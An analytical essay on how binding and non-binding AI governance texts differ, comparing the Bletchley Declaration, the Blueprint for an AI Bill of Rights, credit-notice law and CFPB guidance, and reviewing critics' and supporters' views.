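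Six months after the Bletchley Declaration, China stayed out of the declaration that other governments agreed at the next summit, in South Korea. This could be called a lapse in cooperation, but it would be hard to call it a breach, because China had never said which meetings it would attend or which texts it would accept. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adds that China did not rule out taking part in future and joined the declaration at the following summit, in Paris. The purpose of the cooperation agreed at Bletchley is also qualified. It is to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", so governments kept the most discretion over whether to act, which is the part that would have effects outside the meetings.

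The resolution on science is to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. The network includes existing and new collaborations, even between only two countries, so it need not be a new institution. A joint project between British and Canadian researchers would probably already belong to it. The resolution does not specify an amount of funding. A government would clearly break it by forbidding its scientists to work with foreigners on frontier AI safety. It would arguably also break it by giving such work no funds, staff or public backing, although it might still claim to support the network in spirit.

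The best-known scientific project to come out of the summit is an international report on the state of the science, which the Declaration doesn't mention. Milligan and Deutsch found that the British government had proposed an annual report, with experts nominated by the participating countries, in a document that accompanied the draft. In its summary as chair, the UK government recorded that all the countries present welcomed the idea. Because they did so outside the Declaration, a country that declined to nominate an expert would not have broken a resolution it made there.

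In the last resolution, the governments promise to sustain an "inclusive global dialogue" and to continue research on frontier AI safety. The promise of dialogue is much the same as the promise to cooperate through existing forums, and a government would have to be just as obstructive to break it. The promise to continue research can apply only to a government that already had a research programme on frontier safety in 2023. If that government later closed the programme, it would have stopped doing something it had said it would continue. This is the closest the Declaration comes to a test that one country could fail on its own, but the government could still answer that "we" meant the governments collectively and that other countries were continuing the research.

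### The agenda and the next meeting

The Bletchley Declaration sets out a two-part agenda for frontier AI. First, the governments plan to identify the risks that concern them all, build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and update it as models improve. Second, each government plans to build its own ("respective") risk-based policies, collaborating with the others "as appropriate" while accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances and laws. The declaration suggests that these policies could include more transparency from private developers, tools for safety testing, and officials with the skills to understand the models.

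In principle, a government could fail at the second part by having no policy on frontier risk, but few participants were likely to. At the summit, participants described their existing frameworks to one another. According to the chair's summary, these included the European Union's AI Act, the United States' voluntary measures and executive order, China's governance framework and Britain's plans for AI regulation. These approaches differ greatly in how much they require of companies, but all of them fit the agenda, so it gave no government a reason to change its policy.

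The only date in the Declaration is in its final sentence, "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." The British government had wanted a meeting every six months, according to Milligan and Deutsch. The agreed sentence is weaker and does not commit the governments to meet. Yet it is the easiest part of the Declaration to check, and the governments did meet in 2024, at a second summit co-hosted by South Korea and Britain. The British government had expected France to hold the next summit about a year after Bletchley, but it slipped to 2025.

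### What the governments left out

The Declaration sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a level of capability, above which a developer or a government must act. It doesn't require anyone to test a model, and it sets no deadline for any policy. Governments don't have to report to each other on what they have done, and there is no secretariat to collect or request reports. A government that does nothing faces no consequence beyond embarrassment, and without reports, that happens only if journalists or researchers notice.

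Hill's examples suggest that the Declaration's non-binding status does not explain its lack of specifics. In one non-binding memorandum, the participants intend to meet within sixty days to work out an action plan with timetables. Another stays in operation until a participant gives six months' written notice, and a third provides for the participants to settle disputes by consultation. The governments at Bletchley could have included dates, reports and a procedure for disagreements without creating any legal duties.

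*Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, had proposed much stronger commitments. In its sample wording for the summit, governments would "commit" to an international institution with the exclusive right to do critical frontier research. They would also agree to limit the computing power available for dangerous AI development, and endorse the principle that companies should demonstrate that a system is safe before they develop or deploy it. The 28 governments were unlikely to accept such radical demands in a few weeks, but it would at least have been possible to check later whether they had carried out measures such as the limit on computing power.

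Participants raised milder versions of some of these ideas at Bletchley. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Others suggested that models above certain capability thresholds should have to pass through "gates" before deployment, or that governments should begin testing models early in their training. They also discussed standards for how often a system may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The Declaration includes none of these ideas. The British government recorded them in the chair's summary as "more ambitious policies" for later sessions, and the participants agreed to return to them at the summits in South Korea and France.

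## What separates a non-binding principle from an enforceable rule?

The Declaration is both vague and non-binding, but a text can be one without the other. A non-binding memorandum can set a deadline, and a treaty can be worded so loosely that no government could break it. Asking only whether a text is binding is therefore too crude. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) replaced that question with three scales: obligation, precision and delegation.

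### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is the degree to which a text legally binds people or governments. A state with a legal duty under a treaty cannot drop it when its preferences change. It must perform the duty in good faith even if its domestic law conflicts with the treaty, and it owes reparation if its breach injures another state. A government accused of a breach must also argue from the treaty's wording, purpose and permitted exceptions, because inconvenience is not a legal defense. Obligation ranges from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and duties to "endeavor", to texts whose drafters expressly deny any intention to be bound.

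Precision is how exactly a text specifies what someone has to do. Abbott and colleagues contrast a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with a ban on reckless driving. With the least precise texts, nobody can tell whether anyone is complying. But a precise rule isn't necessarily strict. Drivers who normally do 50 may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Delegation is the authority the parties give someone else to interpret the text, apply it, settle disputes or add to it. It is highest when that body is a court whose judgments bind and which individuals can approach directly, and near its lowest when the body is a forum where governments bargain.

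The scales are independent in principle, but how much a low score on one matters depends on the others. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but companies still take the law very seriously because courts and agencies have the authority to work out what it means. Without such a body, the people a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. The Blueprint's "where appropriate" has this problem, because it leaves a landlord to decide when a tenant may opt out of a score.

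Abbott and colleagues deliberately designed their scales not to measure how demanding a text is or whether anyone obeys it. A declaration and a treaty could have identical content and differ only in legal form. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a text achieved nothing.

### Five texts on the three scales

The table rates the Blueprint, the Declaration and three binding texts on the scales. Executive Order 13891 was President Trump's 2019 instruction to federal agencies not to use guidance to create new duties for the public. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the US statute against discrimination in lending, rated here together with Regulation B, which implements it. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Abbott and colleagues rated the Montreal Protocol themselves, and the other ratings are based on their indicators.

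| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | None. A disclaimer denies any legal effect. | Fairly high. It describes detailed practices, though many have qualifiers. | None. Nobody has authority to interpret or enforce it. |
| Declaration | Very low. Governments "affirm" and "resolve". | Low. Few actions would clearly break it. | Very low. It has no secretariat, only a hope of meeting again. |
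| Executive Order 13891 | High for federal agencies, none for the public. | Fairly high. It lists the ways in which agencies may create binding duties. | Low. The White House supervises, and outsiders cannot sue. |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | High. Lenders must comply. | High on what a refused applicant must be told. | High. Courts, several regulators and the applicant herself can act. |
| Montreal Protocol | High. It binds the states that joined. | High. Its rules are elaborate. | Low. No outside body has much authority to apply it. |

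The Blueprint is moderately precise but explicitly non-binding, as are many technical standards and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord between East and West. An auditor could check whether a company follows much of the Blueprint, for instance whether it tested its system on each demographic group or reports how long people wait for a human review. But if the company had done neither, the auditor could only publish that finding.

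The Declaration is low on all three scales, like the statements of the Group of 7. Unlike the Blueprint, it has no disclaimer, and lawyers ordinarily presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. But Abbott and colleagues cite the US State Department's manual, under which very general undertakings with no criteria for performance often reflect an intention not to be bound. The Declaration's vagueness therefore signals, as a disclaimer would, that it is not binding.

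Of the three binding texts, only the statute rates high on every scale. The Montreal Protocol imposes exact duties but leaves states largely to police themselves. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded it, was also binding but weaker still, because most of its commitments were general exhortations. The executive order bound agencies only until the Biden administration rescinded it.

### A refused loan

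Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan and the bank's model turns her down.

Under the Blueprint, a bank customer "should know that an automated system is being used" and should understand how and why it contributed to the result, according to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*. If the bank tells her nothing, she can complain or take her business elsewhere, but she has no legal claim under the Blueprint because its disclaimer describes it as non-binding.

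The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a credit applicant an enforceable right to reasons, which Congress added in 1976. Once her application is complete, the bank has 30 days to notify her of its decision. If it turns her down, it must give her its specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, explains what counts as a reason in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of Regulation B. The bank must disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors its system actually scored. It cannot leave one out because it looks odd. In the Bureau's example, the notice must list the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to her creditworthiness. Under Regulation B itself, the bank cannot just tell her that she fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards.

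How does a bank find the main reasons in a score? The Bureau accepts several methods. One is to compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest behind. Here is an invented case in which the pass mark is 68 and she scores 45:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
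|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, her biggest shortfall is in existing debts (12 points), followed by length of residence (10). Compared with all applicants, it is in payment history (20 points), followed by existing debts (15). The rule is precise, but it lets the bank use either method, so the bank could lawfully give her a different first reason depending on which it chose.

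The law is also narrower than the Blueprint. The bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. The notice rule also doesn't require the bank to tell her that a model was involved. Some states are going further. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes.

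A rejected borrower's rights depend partly on where the bank got its information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the bank to disclose when it relied on a source other than the borrower or its own files. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) uses rental history as an example, because the same record gives a rejected borrower different rights depending on how the bank obtained it. The Federal Reserve had just warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies and make lending unfair.

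If the bank sends her a useless notice, she can sue. The Act's section on damages, govinfo's *§ 1691e. Civil liability*, makes a lender that breaks any of the Act's requirements liable for her actual losses. She can also seek up to $10,000 in punitive damages, or join a class action, in which punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. These sums are small for a large bank, and proving a loss from a badly written letter may be hard, but she does not need anyone's permission to sue. State attorneys general, the Justice Department and the banking regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance law.

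The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, in July 2025. It alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate of an applicant's college, which made it more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate and unspecific, in breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. No regulator could have brought a case under the Blueprint, which is not binding.

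### The Bureau's guidance on black-box models

Comparing points works for a model that scores each factor separately. In a complex machine-learning model, the factors may interact in ways that even the bank cannot disentangle. Does the bank still owe her specific reasons?

The Bureau answered yes in May 2022, in a circular that appeared the next month in the Federal Register (2022). The duty to give reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology. If a lender cannot give accurate reasons because its model is too opaque, it may not use the model for that decision, and not understanding the model is no defence. The circular allowed methods that approximate a model's reasoning after the event if the lender could validate the approximation, but warned that validation might be impossible for some models. OSTP was stricter, since it wanted only fully transparent models in high-stakes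 settings.

The Bureau based its position on the purposes of the notice rule. A lender that has to explain its refusals has less freedom to discriminate. An applicant who knows the reason can improve her finances, or point out that the lender had the wrong information.

The circular falls between the Blueprint and the Act. It was agency guidance on how the Bureau read a binding law, but by its own terms it imposed no legal requirements and gave nobody an enforceable right. A bank that ignored it risked drawing the Bureau's attention and having a court agree with the Bureau's reading of the Act. This risk gave the circular far more practical weight than the Blueprint, although neither was legally binding. The White House listed the Bureau's position among the federal actions it said would advance the Blueprint.

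On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew the circular and 66 other documents, as it announced in the Federal Register (2025). One of them was a second circular on credit models, CFPB (2024), which addressed whether lenders using AI could rely on a standard checklist of reasons that did not fit the case. The Bureau's acting director gave three grounds for the withdrawals. The Bureau now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement. Finally, nobody was entitled to rely on texts known to be non-binding. The director did not argue that the Bureau had been wrong about black-box models, and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars.

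The legal duty did not change. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for consumers, noted that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all remained as before (NCLC, 2025), and the texts support this. In August 2026 the Bureau's official interpretation still required lenders' reasons to match the factors actually scored and still barred lenders from omitting a principal factor. The circular had relied on those same passages. A bank whose model cannot produce accurate reasons is therefore in the same legal position as in 2022, though the Bureau is less likely to contact it about the problem.

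Binding rules change as well. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). One of the three principal changes removed the provisions supporting claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group without any intention to discriminate. This "effects test" had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. None of the principal changes concerned refusal notices, so the applicant can still find out that the model marked her down for length of residence. But if that factor counts mostly against people of her ethnicity, the federal regulation no longer helps her argue that its use is unlawful.

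The two changes followed different procedures. To amend the regulation, the Bureau had to publish a proposal and take comments. It received about 64,500, most of them hostile by its own account, and went ahead anyway. To withdraw 67 pieces of guidance, it only had to publish a notice. Supporters of a binding rule get warning of a change, a record of objections and something to challenge in court, but they may still lose.

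### How a soft text can harden

Unlike the Bureau's circular, neither the Blueprint nor the Declaration was backed by a statute. But non-binding texts can later acquire legal force in several ways.

The most direct way to make a non-binding text enforceable is for lawmakers to adopt it. Several countries have written the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into their constitutions, and in 1966 governments put many of its ideas into a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A statute can also give a text weight without making it mandatory. The damages section of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that comply in good faith with an interpretation by the Bureau, which gives them a good reason to follow it even though nothing compels them to. The 2022 circular probably would not have qualified, because the Bureau classed it as a general statement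 of policy.

Contracts can also make non-binding principles enforceable, though on a smaller scale. The World Bank has detailed policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples, and as Abbott and colleagues explain, these become legally binding when the bank writes them into its loan agreements. Although Executive Order 13891 sought to limit agency guidance, it made an exception for guidance that the parties had incorporated into a contract. Government purchasing is the obvious way to make AI principles binding by contract. A supplier that signs a contract requiring bias testing must do the testing, even if the clause came from a non-binding document. When OSTP released the Blueprint, the White House promised new policies on how agencies buy AI, but that promise did not itself bind suppliers.

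A company may also bind itself by publicly claiming to follow a non-binding principle. Adopting the Blueprint was voluntary, but if a firm falsely tells its customers that it follows the Blueprint, the Federal Trade Commission can act against the claim as deceptive. In 2021, the commission settled a case over a different promise with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The commission alleged that Everalbum had turned it on for most of them, and the settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with their photos. No comparable case over a promise to follow the Blueprint has come to light. This route hardly exists for the Declaration, because its promises come from governments, and consumer law does not cover those.

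A non-binding principle could also matter in a negligence lawsuit. A court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what a careful organisation would have done, though the court may find the standard too lax or too strict. A patient harmed by a triage tool might point to the Blueprint's advice on testing each new deployment, and the Blueprint's disclaimer would not obviously stop a judge from treating that advice as evidence of good practice. This is speculative, since no court is known to have used either the Blueprint or the Bletchley Declaration in this way.

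The nearest real example is about interpreting a statute. NCLC cites *Midland Funding v. Johnson* (2017), in which the Supreme Court referred to a Federal Trade Commission staff commentary that the commission had withdrawn in 2011. The commentary could not bind the court even when it was in force, and withdrawing it did not weaken its reasoning. A lawyer for the refused applicant can use the Bureau's circular the same way, as an argument that has to persuade on its merits.

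### The case for soft law

People who care about a principle may still choose to leave it unenforceable. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars behind the three scales, argued in a companion article that softer arrangements are often the better choice, not just a failed attempt at hard law. Softer arrangements are easier to agree on, intrude less on national sovereignty, help governments cope with uncertainty, and allow compromise among parties who want different things.

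The plainest advantage of a non-binding text is speed. Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and governments had agreed the Bletchley Declaration by 1 November. No parliament had to ratify it, and negotiators didn't have to worry about how a court would interpret its wording. Binding law can also be quick, however. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol only two years after the Vienna Convention, although they had that treaty to build on.

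Soft law can also bring in governments that would refuse anything firmer. Abbott and colleagues observe that countries that disagree about the norms and guard their autonomy may not accept a higher level of obligation, precision or delegation. This fits AI in 2023, when the United States, China and the European Union had very different ideas about regulation. It is hard to imagine all three signing a binding treaty that autumn. Getting their agreement meant weakening the wording, as the changes to the October draft show.

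Abbott and colleagues concede that nobody had properly established whether states behave differently under binding and non-binding texts, at least where no third party can enforce them. But they note that governments frame agreements with great care, which suggests that governments believe the difference matters. Officials would not have softened the Declaration if they had thought its wording would have no consequences.

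The argument from uncertainty is the most relevant to AI. If nobody knows what next year's models will do, an exact rule written today may regulate the wrong thing, while a non-binding text is easy to correct. This is a persuasive argument against precise rules but a weaker one against binding rules, because lawmakers have long had ways to write binding rules for things they cannot foresee. They can adopt a broad standard and let a court or agency fill it in, as Congress did with the Sherman Act. They can also include an escape clause or let parties leave after giving notice. Most arms control agreements allow a state to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but are binding until it does.

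Guidance that is easy to revise is also easy to withdraw, and the Bureau withdrew 67 documents in a day. NCLC takes some comfort that a later director could restore them just as easily. That might be less reassuring to a bank deciding whether to spend millions on a more explainable model, since the official view could change twice before the model was ready.

### The case against soft law

The main objection to soft law is that it gives no remedy to the person who was wronged. The Blueprint describes how "you should" be treated, but a refused applicant cannot enforce it. Defenders can reply that people and governments follow norms for many reasons besides the threat of a lawsuit, including reputation and the hope that others will reciprocate. They can add that a legal right is worth little if no one enforces it, and that the Bureau has cut its enforcement to what the statutes require.

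The reply about reputation is stronger for governments, which deal with each other repeatedly, than for a landlord unknown to the press. The reply about weak enforcement leaves out the third scale. Congress let several bodies and the applicants themselves enforce the credit laws, so Massachusetts could still pursue Earnest when the Bureau pulled back from enforcement. A white paper gives nobody else the power to act if a government loses interest in it.

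Companies complain that soft law can bind too much. A bank may feel obliged to follow a regulator's guidance even though no legislature passed it and the public never had the chance to comment. The acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made this argument in 2025. Among the examples in the Federal Register notice was a 2023 advisory opinion, which suggested that large banks would probably break the law if they charged customers for information about their own accounts, although the statute does not mention fees. The complaint has some force against an agency that can investigate the companies it advises, though a company can challenge the agency's reading in court, where judges decide for themselves what a statute means. It has almost no force against the Blueprint, because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which published it, had no power to investigate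 anyone.

Critics also suspect that soft law helps governments and companies delay binding rules. A government that has published principles can claim to have acted, a company that has endorsed them can argue that legislation is unnecessary, and the pressure for a binding rule fades. Supporters answer that soft law is often the first step toward binding rules, and they cite the Universal Declaration and the ozone treaties. But soft law does not always harden. Abbott and colleagues mention the international regime on whaling, whose level of legalization has stayed roughly constant, and exchange rates, where the rules became looser as governments moved from fixed to floating rates.

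Neither side can settle the matter with such examples, because a non-binding text delays a binding one only if the binding one could otherwise have been adopted sooner. Useful evidence would be a bill that legislators dropped because a text's principles seemed to be enough, or one that they passed because they could use the principles to draft it.

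## What did supporters and critics say about the Blueprint?

### The "toothless" charge

Common Dreams (2022) reported that Khari Johnson, a senior writer at *Wired*, called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech" on the day OSTP released it. In passages quoted by WRAL TechWire, Johnson wrote that the Blueprint was mainly for the federal government and had no power over the large companies that do most to shape AI. He argued that it would change how people use algorithms only if it influenced what agencies buy and deploy, or helped parents, workers and policymakers ask hard questions.

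Alex Engler, who studied algorithms and policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought critics were wrong to blame OSTP for the Blueprint's lack of enforcement. "OSTP's work was never going to have teeth," he wrote in *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections* in November 2022. He argued that enforcement had to come from agencies with power over particular industries, and gave examples of their work. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed rules on commercial surveillance and ordered companies that had handled data illegally to delete algorithms. The health department was reviewing racial bias in medical algorithms. The housing department led a project on home appraisals, because automated valuations make larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

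Engler preferred action by individual agencies to a single law for all algorithms. An agency can treat software as one part of a larger problem. The housing project, for example, also dealt with how people qualify as appraisers. But his list is weak evidence for the Blueprint itself. Much of the work began before the Blueprint was published in October 2022, so agencies could act without it.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped draft the Blueprint, told Tech Policy Press that OSTP's staff could not talk to regulators without lawyers present. He said the Blueprint might never have appeared if they had held out for a law, but agreed it was reasonable to say the document was not enough. In the same interview, Engler attributed some of the disappointment to the title and said it was "probably a communications error" to call a large advisory document a bill of rights.

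Engler's main criticism was that the White House had no clear plan for coordinating the agencies. He pointed to two earlier failures. A 2020 executive order directed civilian agencies to catalogue their unclassified uses of AI, but the council in charge required only the department, the system's name and a description, and almost every department provided nothing more. A directive the same year asked agencies how their regulatory powers applied to AI. The health department identified 12 relevant statutes. Several departments did not reply, and the Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978.

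Agencies had received instructions in both cases and mostly ignored them or did the minimum, so they were unlikely to do more for a paper that instructed nobody. This is a stronger argument for calling the Blueprint "toothless" than its lack of power over technology companies, which OSTP could not have changed.

Some agencies also lacked the necessary powers. Engler pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can demand data from a payments company such as Venmo, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can enforce discrimination law only against employers that use HireVue's hiring software, not against HireVue itself. Venkatasubramanian replied that a Labor Department office supervising federal contractors could close part of that gap. Engler wanted the White House to document such barriers and publish a list of next steps.

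The strongest argument for the Blueprint was that it would get agencies' attention. In Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the transcript of a December panel discussion, Harlan Yu called the Blueprint "mile one of a long marathon". Yu, who ran Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, thought agencies needed pressure from the top. He recalled that very few of the federal agencies' racial equity plans he had read addressed technology at all.

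Other supporters cared more about the Blueprint's details. EPIC's counsel Ben Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, copied out the passages that someone could act on, such as those on testing before deployment and on not selling sensitive data. His list is a good answer to the news site Protocol, which complained in a headline that the Blueprint lacked specific recommendations. It doesn't answer *Wired*'s criticism, and Winters didn't claim that it did. He said EPIC would keep pushing for laws. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2023), an advocacy group, called the Blueprint "possibly the most significant" AI policy initiative in the country and wanted a federal advisory committee to carry its recommendations forward.

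By the following summer, supporters were asking the White House to turn the principles into requirements. In an August letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2023) called for agencies and contractors to show that a system protected people from discrimination before anyone funded, bought or used it. Supporters therefore largely agreed with *Wired* about what the Blueprint lacked but disagreed about whether it was a useful place to start.

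### Police and national security

Some people who welcomed the rest of the Blueprint criticized its legal disclaimer. Yu said he was "extremely troubled" by it because it seemed to exclude the activities where people most need protection. Engler wrote that the non-binding principles were "especially nonbinding to law enforcement". He also noted that nobody from law enforcement had spoken at the launch, and that the accompanying list of federal actions had no standards for police use of AI.

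Jerome Greco, who supervised digital forensics at the Legal Aid Society in New York, told the Brookings panel how this affects defendants. Police run a picture through facial recognition software and put the man it suggests into a photo lineup. If a witness picks him out, the prosecution relies on the witness at trial and never mentions the software, so Greco has no hearing at which to challenge the original match, however poor it was. The principle of notice and explanation would help his client, but the disclaimer says that notice to suspects may not be appropriate. Greco added that four amendments in the original Bill of Rights exist to restrain this kind of power.

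Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the campaign group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, went further, calling the paper a blueprint for "normalizing and accelerating AI surveillance" in Gizmodo's *Biden’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’ Sounds Nice, But That’s About It*. His group objected that the White House was endorsing police use of AI when more than a dozen cities had already banned tools such as facial recognition from public use.

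The blog A Future Worth Thinking About counted 16 uses of "law enforcement" in the Blueprint, 14 of them about why the principles might have to give way. It found the same for 10 of the 11 uses of "national security". The count is somewhat unfair because it misses passages that use other words. The Blueprint's examples of harm include an algorithm that kept sending police to neighbourhoods they already visited, even when crime was higher elsewhere, because it had learned from earlier arrests. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also names criminal justice as a sensitive domain.

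The exception can be defended on its wording. OSTP wrote that police and regulators may need to protect rights through "alternate mechanisms" consistent with the principles, so they are not completely exempt. The Blueprint is also non-binding, so excusing the police from it removes no legal duty. Greco partly agreed. He doubted that police would have followed the principles anyway, and guessed that the drafters had wanted to avoid a pointless fight. But he thought an explicit exemption "emboldens them". He was right to worry about the signal it sends, because a non-binding paper has few other ways to influence behavior.

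The drafters never fully defended the disclaimer in public. Venkatasubramanian told Tech Policy Press that governing AI in law enforcement was "still work in progress". He shared much of the critics' diagnosis, saying that police use many of these tools, including software that separates mixed DNA samples, during investigations, which get much less scrutiny than evidence in court. He did not explain why the disclaimer was there. Sorelle Friedler represented OSTP on the Brookings panel. After Yu raised the exemption, Friedler spoke about putting the weight of the White House behind civil rights but did not mention the exemption. When Greco described the facial recognition problem, Friedler replied that protections should be in place before harm occurs, so that people don't have to litigate. That is a good principle, but the disclaimer lets the police set it aside. Greco then attacked the exemption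 directly, and the moderator moved on to data privacy.

Yu assumed that politics had made the disclaimer unavoidable, which may have been true in 2022 but was not true for long. The Policing Project found that later draft guidance from the White House budget office would cover federal law enforcement, although with waivers that the group wanted to narrow.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

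The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had the opposite worry. News reports quoted its warning that the Blueprint "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage". WRAL TechWire's story left out a condition that appears in the full statement printed below it. Jordan Crenshaw, who led the Chamber's technology work, wrote that some recommendations could have this effect "if enacted into rules by policymakers". His warning was therefore consistent with *Wired*'s point that the Blueprint itself had no force, because it concerned rules that might later be based on the Blueprint.

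Crenshaw objected to the term "automated systems", which he thought was so broad that basic computing could face the same oversight as highly complex decision systems. The Chamber supported a national privacy law, but for AI it wanted voluntary, risk-based frameworks like the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then writing. An unnamed expert argued in FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* that the Blueprint does not properly separate the companies that create a system from those that deploy it. The expert said this distinction matters a great deal for liability, and that the uncertainty could keep firms from releasing new technology.

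The Chamber's reading of the definition was incomplete. Crenshaw did not mention that the second part of the scope test leaves out software with no meaningful effect on people, or that OSTP wanted measures to be proportionate to the harm. The definition was also broad on purpose, because a rule that exempted basic computing would miss some of the software that does the most harm. Engler said that many of the models that matter most, such as those used to approve mortgages or car loans, are much simpler than what people usually call AI. Venkatasubramanian added that a company can call logistic regression, a standard statistical method, "AI" when it is selling and something else when a regulator asks.

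Friedler addressed cost by arguing that testing and monitoring were already normal in software engineering. OSTP wanted companies to add practices such as checking results across demographic groups. She thought trustworthy products could give companies a competitive advantage, but admitted that some of these practices were hard to do well. Venkatasubramanian compared the protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster safely.

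Neither side estimated what compliance would cost, so the claim about competitiveness and Friedler's answer to it were both guesses. The complaint about liability is the strongest part of the business case, because a legislature would have to decide which company owes which duty before it could write the Blueprint into law.

### The Blueprint and the NIST framework

NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress told it in 2020 to write an AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST published the final version on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations on how to "map, measure, manage, and govern" the risks of AI. The government then had two non-binding texts, the Blueprint and the framework, on overlapping subjects.

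Six days earlier, two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Frank Lucas and James Comer, had written to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar. House Science Committee Republicans announced the letter under the title "White House is Giving Conflicting Guidance on Artificial Intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP’s AI Bill of Rights*, the chairmen alleged conflicts "in numerous instances", including over how to define AI and what makes it trustworthy. One of their 17 questions, Akin Gump's *House GOP Leaders Voice Concerns about Conflicting Guidance on AI* (2023) noted, was whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST.

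In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch*, Nelson (2023) called the Blueprint and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework "complementary frameworks" and said that the offices behind them had contributed to each other's work. White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar defended both documents in a written reply, published that summer in FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She wrote that they "are not contradictory", that the Blueprint could not have a rival definition of AI because it does not define AI, and that both protect intellectual property when outsiders evaluate a system. Representative Frank Lucas was not satisfied and said that any discrepancy could confuse companies.

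NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. The Blueprint's term, "automated system", also covers software that only collects data or interacts with people.

| System | An AI system for NIST? | In the Blueprint's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that scores prospective tenants | Yes | Yes |
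| A program that recommends chess moves | Yes | No, since it doesn't affect anyone's rights or opportunities |
| An online form for claiming benefits, which predicts nothing | Probably not | Yes, since a fault could cost people their benefits |

Each definition covers systems that the other leaves out, so Lucas and Comer were right that the texts differ. But they did not show a contradiction, because the definitions never force an organisation to break one text in order to follow the other. The owner of the chess program can follow NIST's text and ignore the Blueprint, and the landlord's supplier can follow both. The texts do not conflict on trustworthiness either. By Nelson's description, NIST wanted AI to be safe, secure, fair, accountable and protective of privacy. The Blueprint adds the option of a human alternative, which is compatible with everything on that list. In July 2023, EPIC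 (2023) quoted recommendations from both texts side by side in a submission to OSTP, although an advocacy group does not have to manage compliance with them.

The chairmen's complaint about confusion is more reasonable. A company that wanted to follow both texts would need two lists of its systems. Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that there were inconsistencies "for sure", but doubted they mattered much while both texts were non-binding. They would matter if either text became a basis for legal duties. Lucas and Comer also complained, reasonably, that OSTP's process was less rigorous and open than NIST's. OSTP had consulted widely, but NIST had published several drafts for comment.

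### Predictions to test

If Johnson was right, any effect of the Blueprint should appear mainly in what agencies bought and deployed. Engler's account implies more activity in hiring, credit and health, where agencies were already interested, and little in workplace surveillance or access to higher education. Activity alone would not show that the Blueprint had influence. Stronger evidence would be an agency that changed its plans because of the Blueprint, or did something that its existing projects and direct orders cannot explain.

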